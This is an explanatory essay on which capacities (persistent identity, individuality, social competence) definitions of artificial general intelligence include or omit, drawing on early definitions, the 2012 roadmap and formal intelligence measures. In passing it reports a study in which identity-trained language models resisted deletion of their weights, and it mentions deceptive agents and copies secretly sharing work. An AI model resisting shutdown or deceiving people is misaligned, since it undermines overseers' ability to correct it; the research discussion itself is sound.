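# What Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence Include and Leave Out

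## How a definition can include or leave out a capacity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches a human in the breadth and level of its abilities. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Researchers disagree about which abilities AGI must have, and every definition they have proposed requires some human capacities and leaves out others. A capacity is something a system can do or a property it has, such as planning, remembering, or cooperating with a colleague.

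Most definitions include reasoning, knowledge and learning. There is much less agreement about three other capacities. Persistent identity means remaining the same agent over time. Individuality means being one bounded agent that others can tell apart from its copies, its parts and its surroundings. Social competence is the ability to understand other agents and act well with them. Human employees already have all three, which may be why these capacities are easy to overlook when someone lists what a machine would need.

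### What people use the definitions for

Researchers first used the term AGI to set a goal. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to revive its older ambition. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, later wrote AGI into its mission.

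Forecasters need a definition of AGI to know what event they are dating. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was naming 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Unless he meant the same thing by AGI both times, the two forecasts don't show that he changed his mind about the speed of progress.

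Payments and commercial rights can depend on how a contract defines AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. He cites a press report that a 2023 agreement between the companies set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. An accountant can check that threshold, but it includes no human capacity. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel did so. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) described payments that run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

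In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee whose duties include making policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but does not define AGI.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Such a claim is hard even to dispute because, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AI met some older definitions years ago and still lacks faculties that other definitions require.

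A research goal can be useful even if it is fairly vague, but contracts and forecasts need to define clearly what counts as AGI. The same gap in a definition may therefore do no harm in a laboratory's mission statement but a lot of harm in a revenue agreement.

### Four ways to treat a capacity

A definition *names* a capacity when its text explicitly mentions it, just as a hotel's advertisement for a night receptionist might ask for fluent French. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named a social capacity in 1970 when he predicted a machine that would, among other things, play office politics.

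The advertisement also lists balancing the till at the end of the shift. It doesn't mention arithmetic, but nobody could balance a till without it, so arithmetic is *implied*. Tests of AGI often imply capacities in the same way. To pass the "coffee test", usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. This requires sight, movement and some idea of where people keep their mugs.

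The hotel also assumes that the person it interviews is the person who will turn up on Tuesday, and again on Wednesday, still knowing where the keys hang. This capacity is not mentioned in the advertisement or checked in the interview. It is *presupposed*, in roughly the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), which is information that speakers take for granted and do not put forward as their main point. One sign of a presupposition is that it still holds when the result is bad. "The new receptionist was hopeless" and "the new receptionist was excellent" both assume a single continuing receptionist. Similarly, whether a report says that an AI system passed or failed an exam, it assumes that one system sat it.

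Finally, a line at the bottom of the advertisement reads "no driving licence needed", so driving is *excluded*. Mitchell describes a larger exclusion in the history of AGI. When it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions stopped covering physical tasks, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A definition can also leave out a capacity without mentioning it. The advertisement doesn't mention singing, and none of the receptionist's duties requires it. Such an omission has the same effect as an explicit exclusion, except that a reader cannot tell whether anybody decided on it.

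Implied and presupposed capacities are easy to confuse because neither appears in the wording. The difference is whether a candidate without the capacity would fail. Someone who cannot add will fail at the till, so the ability to add is implied. Someone who forgets everything overnight can still pass a one-night trial shift, so that trial presupposes lasting memory. A month-long trial implies it, since the manager would notice the problem within days. The same job advertisement can therefore imply or presuppose lasting memory, depending on the length of the trial.

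### The parts of the three capacities

A definition can also include one part of a capacity and leave out the rest. Philosophers have long warned of this with identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* opens by describing a range of loosely connected questions rather than a single problem.

Persistent identity in AGI can be divided into four parts. Lasting memory is the ability to retain what happened and use it later. According to a textbook chapter from Broadview Press, John Locke held that a person's identity consists in the chain of remembered experiences. Stable character means having the same dispositions from one occasion to the next. A self-model is an agent's representation of what it is, what it can do and what it has done. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing over time, which doesn't require resemblance. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy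 (2011) gives the example of a woman of 50 and the girl she was at 15, who may have little in common but are the same person. An agent or object can have some of these parts without the others. A patient with severe amnesia has lost much of her memory, but she may keep her character and is still the same woman. Two calculators off the same production line behave identically but are separate objects.

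Individuation, in the Broadview chapter's terms, is what makes an agent this one and not another, whereas persistence is what makes it the same agent as an earlier one. An individual has a boundary that determines what belongs to it. For an AI system the boundary matters in practice, because a model usually works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Which score describes the system depends on what counts as part of it. An individual is also unified, meaning that its parts work as one agent. The lawyers in a firm may together know more law than any one of them does. Similarly, the AGI Society points out that abilities shown across several AI systems do not necessarily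 belong to any one of them.

The remaining part is being distinct from one's copies, which has no close human parallel. The same trained parameters (a model's "weights") can run on many machines at once. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five openly available models on plain statements that "I" refers to the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the set of preferences, depending on the version. The training text contained no wishes or intentions. They then told each model about a second deployment identical to its own and asked whether that deployment was itself. Before the training, fewer than 1% of responses were yes. Afterwards, 70% were yes for models that identified with their weights and 0% for models that identified with the running process.

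Training also changed the models' choices. Weights-trained models rejected the deletion of their weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Yet they approved their own shutdown in 74% of responses when an identical deployment would take over the work, compared with 47% for the untrained models. These results come from choices in written scenarios, so they are evidence of how models answer, but not of which answer is correct. They still pose a problem for any definition that refers to "a system" and assumes it is clear what counts as one.

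Social competence begins with knowledge about people in general, for example that mourners do not want a sales call. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what a particular person believes, wants and feels. Skilled interaction means using both while the other person is reacting, for example by knowing when to stop talking or how to recover after giving offense. Tests tend to measure the parts that can be assessed in writing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a theory-of-mind benchmark in which models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the characters believe. A model could do well on that benchmark and still negotiate badly, because nobody in a negotiation would prompt it with questions about what the other side believes.

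The last part of social competence is acceptance by others in a role. This lies partly outside the system, just as a lawyer needs a court to admit her as well as knowledge of the law. It is reasonable to leave acceptance out of a definition of AGI based purely on ability. There is less reason to leave it out of a definition based on replacing workers, because people can prevent a machine from doing a job it has the skills for by refusing to deal with it.

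### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Stable character and cooperation raise a further difficulty because they depend only partly on ability. A person may be able to cooperate but seldom do so. Researchers call what a system can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but tends to favor one gender or age group, so its assignments are unfair or inefficient even though it could produce better ones.

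The two also behave differently when one tries to measure them. For a capability, testers commonly use a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

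P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits that the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1, which gives a hill-shaped curve. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, and both choices are worth less on average. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the hill becomes the ordinary capability curve, so the older model is a special case of the newer one.

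When the team used prompts to push six families of models toward one extreme or the other, tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on tasks held back for checking, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either did alone. The gain was not uniform. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that it appeared for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied. Their own battery is at an early stage and covers 28 propensities, including cooperativeness and the main personality traits. One language model wrote the test items and a second rated them. The second model's ratings matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

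The difference between a capability and a propensity matters for AGI because most people phrase a definition as a minimum standard, such as being at least as good as a human at some task. A minimum standard suits a capability but suits a propensity badly, since a negotiator can be too accommodating as well as too stubborn, and the right amount varies with the negotiation. A definition made only of minimum standards will therefore tend to include the abilities involved in stable character and social competence but leave out the propensities. Safety researchers already distinguish capability from propensity. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it.

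### When an omission matters

Every definition omits something, so an omission is not a flaw in itself. An omission is substantive if it changes which systems qualify, when they qualify, or what we can infer when they do. Otherwise, it is incidental. For example, a definition of AGI that requires a system to draft good contracts but does not mention spelling has an incidental gap, because any system that drafts good contracts can spell.

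Psychologists have an older check that looks similar, called content validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of what it claims to measure or "only an easily measurable subset". Applying this check requires knowing the full scope first. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. They advise authors to state which aspects they have excluded. The scope of AGI is itself in dispute. The test for a substantive omission partly avoids this problem because it depends on consequences, on which people may agree even when they mean different things by intelligence.

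A definition might count as AGI any system that performs all desk tasks, such as drafting contracts and filing tax returns, as well as a skilled professional, with tests that each finish within a day. A system that met this standard but forgot every client overnight would qualify. If the definition also required lasting memory, the system would not qualify, and AGI would not arrive until the memory problem was solved. The example is plausible, since Hassabis, in an April 2026 interview that Tom's Guide cites, listed memory and continual learning among the things AI still lacks. Leaving out memory would also mislead people who hear "all desk tasks" and suppose that the system could take over a financial adviser's clients, because it would forget them overnight. The omission is substantive because it changes which systems qualify, when AGI arrives and whether people's inferences are correct,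 though any one of these would be enough.

A defender of the definition could reply that looking after a client for ten years is itself a desk task. The definition would then have implicitly required memory, so the forgetful system never met it, and the tests were too short to show this. This seems to be a correct reading of the definition, but the defender must concede that anyone who relied on the tests got the wrong answer.

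The other reply is that the company could have the system write notes each evening and read them each morning. If trials show that the notes are good enough for client work, then leaving out memory *inside the model* was incidental, because the model and notes together do the whole job. But this would settle only the question of memory, not individuality. Forty copies could read the same notes in the morning and all greet the widow by name, and no test of desk work would determine whether she had met one of them the day before or all of them.

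## Early definitions and the 2012 roadmap

Several early descriptions of general AI mention other people or the machine's self, while many later definitions mention neither. But one early author explicitly left out anything a machine didn't need for its work.

### Minsky, Gubrud, and Goertzel and Pennachin

Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported for Life magazine on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block in another room and push it off a platform. He quoted Minsky, who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, joke, fight and "play office politics".

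Most of this list involves other people. Office politics is probably the hardest item, because it requires working out what colleagues want and remembering for months who did whom a favor. The words come from a magazine interview, so Minsky may have chosen the examples to be vivid. When Darrach asked other researchers about the prediction, many thought 15 years more likely, but he reports no objection to the list.

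Minsky added that the machine would then educate itself and reach genius level within months, which implies lasting memory.

Darrach also described early work on machine personality. John Loehlin, a psychologist at the University of Texas, had written a program called Aldous with three emotions. Love made it signal approach, fear made it signal withdrawal and anger made it signal attack. Loehlin could change Aldous's personality by adjusting the strength of these responses, and he could make two Aldouses get acquainted, become friends or fight. Aldous had almost no intelligence, so a definition of AGI that required only "a personality" would be easy to meet.

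Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discussed how new technologies could set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious or have any other competence "not strictly relevant to their application".

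Gubrud therefore excluded the self and social life unless the work required them. His examples include running a mine and planning a battle, and it is hard to tell whether such work requires either. A mine manager has to deal with miners, but Gubrud expected machines to take over production entirely, and a machine that manages other machines may never have to deal with people.

Gubrud also saw some human traits as limits on what armies and factories can do. People get tired, go home and resist being sent into senseless wars, whereas a fully automated war machine would obey without delay. Machines could also be copied, so nobody would have to educate each new one for 20 years, and their owners could network whole armies of them. Gubrud's definition doesn't require individuality, and he thought the technology dangerous partly because it would be easy to copy.

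Ten years later, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) presented the same phrase as a new name for a neglected field. They wrote that AGI, loosely speaking, means systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. This definition includes one part of persistent identity, the self-model. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and describe a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

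Pennachin and Goertzel used self-understanding to judge real systems, including Soar, a long-running attempt by the AI pioneer Allen Newell and others to build a unified theory of cognition in software. They objected that Soar's builders had not designed it for real autonomy or self-understanding, and called it a disembodied problem-solving tool. But they did not say how much self-understanding counts as a reasonable degree, though presumably they wanted more than the information a printer has about itself when it reports that it is out of ink.

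They were less demanding about social competence. They discussed the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which includes interpersonal intelligence (understanding others) and intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), but their list of five abilities for an AGI contains neither. The list includes other people only as teachers or among the "other intelligent systems" that an AGI should be able to learn from.

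Their discussion of human intelligence suggests why. They thought much of it consists of special-purpose abilities that evolved for common situations, including social ones. A person with poor social intuition but strong logic could in principle still solve a difficult social problem, but slowly and awkwardly. On this view, social skill is a shortcut that a sufficiently general reasoner might not need, although they guessed that any AGI with limited resources would need some shortcuts of this kind.

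The trouble with this argument is that many social problems have a time limit. Someone who works out by evening that she offended a colleague at lunch has reasoned correctly, but too late to keep him from complaining about her all afternoon.

### How researchers drew up the roadmap

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a common route to their goal. Adams, Arel, Goertzel and nine colleagues published the resulting roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2012.

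The 2012 roadmap starts from requirements that John Laird and Robert Wray had proposed for human-level systems. Two of these are that other agents must affect how well an agent does, and that the agent's existence must be "long-term and continual". A test that met both conditions would imply some social competence and some lasting memory, even if nobody listed either as an ability. The roadmap also changes one requirement so that a system can alter its own structure dramatically over time, provided it does so without a programmer's help. It does not discuss whether the system would still be the same agent afterwards.

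The 2012 roadmap charts progress toward human-level intelligence along two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from a baby's grasping to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who held that children learn to think through speech, through help from adults and more able peers, and through the tools and ideas of their culture. The roadmap places full human-level intelligence at the far end of both axes, so a system that progressed only in solitary reasoning would never reach it.

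Finally, they listed competencies drawn from discussion at the workshop. They called the list an intuitive aid for inventing tasks and said that cognitive science could not yet supply anything close to a complete one. They made the list anyway because, without it, researchers would tend to pick a test environment and then measure only what was easy to measure there.

The list has 14 areas, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning and emotion. One area, modeling self and other, contains self-awareness, awareness of others, relationships, self-control, theory of mind, sympathy and empathy. Another, social interaction, contains communication, appropriateness, social inference, cooperation, competition and relationships. Other areas also include social abilities, such as social planning under planning and altruism under motivation.

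This list covers social competence more fully than the definitions by Minsky, Gubrud, or Goertzel and Pennachin. It also covers two parts of persistent identity, since self-awareness involves a self-model and the memory area includes episodic memory (memory for particular events). Stable character is harder to find, because the list includes traits such as altruism and self-control but doesn't require a system to stay the same from one month to the next.

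The 2012 roadmap does not include individuality. Adams and colleagues came closest to it when they considered a "big switch statement", a bundle of separate programs, one for each task, with a simple mechanism for choosing among them. This is the law firm problem again, in which no single member has all the abilities of the group. Adams and colleagues preferred not to encourage such bundles but did not rule them out.

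The 2012 roadmap called for any full set of test tasks to cover all 14 areas, but it also suggested that a system performing well on tasks from 90% of them, in several test settings, could justify a claim to be "almost there" in reaching human-level intelligence. A system that failed at both social interaction and modeling self and other, and so had no idea what anyone else was thinking, could still succeed in the remaining 12 areas, or about 86%, just short of that threshold.

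### What the roadmap's scenarios test

To turn the list into tests, the 2012 roadmap proposes scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with a place to perform them. It counts seven and describes six in detail. The scenarios differ greatly in how much contact with people they involve.

In the video-game scenario, a system has to learn games its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller. Its opponents are preprogrammed, so it doesn't need to understand other people. The grade-school reading scenario requires some understanding of people, because the system has to judge an author's purpose as well as follow the plot, but it interacts with others only if the curriculum includes group exercises. In the story and scene scenario, the system retells a story as a film or describes a film in words. The 2012 roadmap notes that these tests ignore the system's own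 needs and its interaction with its surroundings.

The preschool scenario places a robot or virtual character among blocks, balls and people to talk to. One sample task tests theory of mind. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Another task tests episodic memory by asking a robot about occasions when it received an unusually large or small reward. The robot should remember those occasions better than ordinary ones.

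The school scenario is the most social. A virtual student joins a real high-school class and appears to the others on a big screen. It must make academic progress at a human student's level, understand human minds and handle classroom relationships. Evaluators could survey its classmates and measure whether its presence helped or harmed their learning. This comes close to testing whether people accept the system in a role, which few tests of AGI attempt.

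In the same scenario, if the system could not yet recognize speech or gestures, hidden staff could do this for it without telling the classmates. That is a sensible way to study one ability before others are ready. But if the classmates then said that the new student was a good listener, their judgment would be based partly on the staff's work.

Adams and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their scenarios. They said structured social interaction, including negotiation, leadership, collaboration and joint decision-making, might need more attention. Their list of competencies therefore covered more than their tests did.

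### The informal tests

The roadmap also includes the coffee test. According to Adams and colleagues, Wozniak had only expressed doubt that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. They turned his remark into a test involving a householder with no special knowledge of robots. The robot must knock, explain itself, and enter only if invited. It may ask questions, and it must make the coffee to the householder's taste. It must also respond properly if it has the wrong house or is not welcome.

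This version implies some social competence, mostly manners and the ability to follow directions. It implies little about persistence over time, because the robot only has to remember how the householder takes her coffee until it has served the cup. It could then forget the whole visit and still pass.

In the "robot college student" test, a machine enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree. A degree takes years, so the test implies lasting memory much more clearly than the coffee test does. How far it implies social competence depends on the course. A student of drama or nursing has to work with other people, but someone taking mathematics by distance learning might hardly speak to anyone. The test also presupposes that one student attends the lectures and sits the exams. A machine could secretly divide this work among copies of itself, which would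 get human twins expelled, and the university might not notice.

The broadest of these tests comes from Nils Nilsson, who had helped lead the Shakey project. Adams and colleagues quote a 2005 passage in which Nilsson claims that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He then argues for building general-purpose systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs humans can do. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's test as their overall goal and regarded the coffee test as a special case of it.

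A system could do most paid tasks while failing at those that depend on trust or persuasion, but a system that could learn any job would have to be able to teach six-year-olds and negotiate with kidnappers. Nilsson's wish for systems that people can teach also implies lasting memory. In that passage, he did not mention identity or social skill by name.

### Why later definitions left these capacities out

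Some of the reasons for a shorter definition appeared in the early work. Gubrud's reason was relevance, because he cared about what machines could do in factories and wars. Goertzel and Pennachin worried about using humans as the standard for machines that might not work like humans, so they preferred the name AGI to "human-level intelligence." They also praised mathematical descriptions of general intelligence as a statement of the ultimate goal. The measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, for example, averages an agent's success across all computable environments without referring to any human capacity.

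Pennachin and Goertzel also rejected the idea that an AGI must pass the Turing test, in which a program tries to seem human in a written conversation. They thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to talk convincingly about having the flu. This is a good argument against requiring a machine to imitate people, but it doesn't rule out requiring the machine to get along with them, since a doctor who has never had the flu can still be kind and useful to someone who has it.

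Adams and colleagues considered a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI practically impossible because too little was known, and they thought their own list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient. That is a reason not to base a strict definition on such a list. But the same doubt applies to every item, so it doesn't explain why later authors usually kept reasoning and often dropped empathy.

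Other explanations are conjecture. A plausible one is that some tests are easier to run. A grader can mark the question about Sam and the ball in seconds, whereas the school scenario needs a willing school and a class of teenagers. The retreat from physical tasks that Mitchell describes may also have played a part. Once a definition no longer required a robot, it dropped the coffee test, including the householder.

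The purpose of the definitions may also have changed. Goertzel and Pennachin were describing a mind they hoped to build, so they had to think about how it would understand and control itself. A forecaster or an investor mainly wants to know when machines will be able to do certain work, and may not care whether they have worries of their own. Lists of human capacities still appeared, however, and Google DeepMind later drew up one with ten cognitive faculties.

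## Definitions that list no capacities

Some researchers avoided the dispute over which capacities to include by defining intelligence without listing any. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. It then defined intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

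Legg and Hutter thought of intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning. They allowed that a machine might get the same effect from capacities that humans don't have. When critics asked about consciousness and emotions, they replied that these matter only if they measurably affect performance. They would presumably say the same about identity and social skill. One of the definitions they collected, by the psychologist Anne Anastasi, refers to the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. Legg and Hutter commented that culture is part of the agent's environment. On this view, a new employee's colleagues are part of her environment, and she needs social skill only if she would do worse without it.

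### How an agent earns its score

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. Nobody tells the agent what its goal is. It has to work this out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. The agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π).

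π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

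There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, when an IQ test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial exists that fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

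One of their sample environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the next turn by sliding down. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom unless it climbs by accident. Another environment gives a reward only when the agent does the opposite of what it did last time, so an agent that cannot recall its previous action cannot exploit the pattern. Planning and memory therefore raise an agent's score, although the formula mentions neither.

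On this measure, a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank. Much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

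Υ also has no threshold above which a system counts as AGI, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The formula is therefore more useful for thinking about what intelligence is than for deciding whether a company has built AGI.

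### The agent that the formula takes for granted

The same symbol π stands for the agent from the first turn to the last. The agent and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards, and the environment cannot rewrite the agent, copy it or switch it off. The set-up therefore assumes one lasting agent with a fixed boundary.

Legg and Hutter place no limits on what is behind that boundary, and mention that it could be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Suppose this person plays the first 100 turns, then hands the keyboard and her notes to a colleague. Under the formula, the two still count as a single agent, because one rule can describe her style of play up to turn 100 and his afterwards. The change of player lowers the score only if he plays worse than she did. Twelve specialists who vote on each move would also count as one agent, as would identical copies of a program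 that take shifts.

An agent that forgets its earlier turns will do badly in many environments, so the formula implies memory within each of them. But the agent starts every new environment with an empty history, so forgetting everything between environments would not lower its score. Legg and Hutter noted that testers who ran through environments from the shortest description to the longest would have to reset the agent in between, so that it could not cheat by learning the order.

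A defender could reply, as with the financial adviser's clients, that 30 years of work for one family is a single environment, in which forgetting would hurt performance. But a family is complicated to describe, so that environment would get little weight and forgetting would have little effect on the score.

### How little other people weigh

If a simple game takes 30 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. Adding other players whose behavior takes another 1,000 bits to describe lowers the weight to 2^(−1,030). A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, so even these players' behavior is fairly simple. Yet the game without them counts for 2^1,000 times as much, a number with 302 digits. An agent could fail completely in the game with other players and make up for it by improving its expected reward in the simple game by one part in 2^1,000.

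This comparison involves only two environments, and there are many long ones whose tiny weights add up. A short program can also produce other agents without describing them individually, for example by simulating simple physical laws until something evolves. Even so, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) judged in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that, for most choices of reference machine, the probability of meeting other agents under this kind of weighting is almost zero, though they did not calculate it.

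The reference machine is the idealized computer on which the programs run, and K depends on it. Switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for the new machine to imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines. But the difference between the two games is also a fixed number of bits, so switching machines can shrink it. On a machine with those particular players built in, the social game might need only 35 bits, and the simple game would then count for just 32 times as much. Legg and Hutter accepted that agents' rankings can change with the machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines but said nobody had yet found an elegant solution.

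The formula therefore includes social competence, but gives it almost no weight on some machines and a good deal on others. Whoever chooses the machine decides how much social competence counts, which undermines the claim that Υ avoids human judgments about what to include.

Occam's razor may not justify the weights in any case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to connect intelligence with good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the mathematical definition's appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring the simpler of two explanations for the same evidence does not imply that an agent's performance in a simple world matters more.

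### Weighting environments by who survives in them

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared the universal weights to a way of evaluating agents for Mars. They cited a study in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills in dealing with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills. If social skill sets human intelligence apart, a measure that gives almost no weight to other agents misses something important. However, the study is evidence about how humans differ from other apes, and a machine might reach the same general ability in another way.

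Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two founders of the theory of natural selection. Each environment now consists of a base world plus a population of agents. Both start out with weights that favor simplicity. The agents then act and collect rewards, and an agent whose average reward so far is R, on a scale from −1 to 1, dies at each step with probability

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε,

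where δ and ε are small positive constants. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the best possible record has a 1% chance of dying at each step and an agent with the worst has a 51% chance. New agents replace the dead. Every so often a new base world replaces the old one while the agents stay, so an agent cannot survive for long just by mastering one world.

After i steps, the weight of a base world μ together with m agents is

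p = p(μ) · q(π₁) · q(π₂) · … · q(πₘ),

where p(μ) still favors simple worlds, but q is the probability of finding a given agent after i steps of this process. These weights take the place of 2^(−K(μ)) in the formula for Υ, while an agent still earns its score by collecting reward. The 1,000 bits for the other players in the earlier example would matter less and less as i grew, and what would matter more is how well such players survive.

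This change implicitly requires social competence, because an agent surrounded by capable survivors has to predict what they will do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe the relevant skills as "mind-reading" and manipulation, and they note that scarce rewards would encourage competition while shared rewards could encourage cooperation. The change doesn't require kindness, since an agent skilled at deception would do very well in some of these worlds.

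The proposal still assumes that agents are individuals. Each agent is a separate machine with its own rewards, and the environment must treat all the agents alike, so that renumbering them would change nothing. Human workplaces rarely work this way, since a customer who was promised a refund cares which of two equally polite clerks promised it.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues admitted that their distribution cannot be computed and gives infinitely many definitions, one for each choice of population size, number of steps and other settings. As a practical substitute, they suggested testing agents in rounds and placing the best agents from each round alongside those tested in the next. They also noted that some reference machine could in theory give Legg and Hutter's formula roughly the same weights as theirs, though finding it would be much like defining the new distribution from scratch.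 Their objection therefore applies only to the usual choice of weights, not to the rest of Legg and Hutter's approach.

### Putting the agent inside its environment

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) challenged the fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. It pointed out that an agent outside its environment is immortal. A real AI system runs on a computer that people can unplug or reprogram, and a system that doesn't account for this may take serious risks.

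They changed the set-up in two steps. First, they let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory. On each turn the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment determines what the next version will actually be. Second, they made the environment run the agent's computations, so that the agent has only as much computing power as its surroundings provide. The value of an agent's history then becomes

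V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over every possible next version of the agent, πₜ. The term ρ represents the world and gives the probability of each next version, given all the previous ones. A utility function, u, scores how well things are going from 0 to 1, and γₜ sets how much each moment counts. The most intelligent agent is the initial version, π₁, that leads to the highest value without exceeding a set length.

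This definition replaces Legg and Hutter's single agent π with a series of versions, of which the designers choose only the first. It has no separate terms for actions and observations, because the environment can write anything into the agent. It also omits the explicit sum over environments, although ρ can itself be a weighted mixture of many possible worlds.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a square block of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may soon blur. If the utility were instead the number of live cells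 on the whole grid, the agent could succeed even if it dissolved completely.

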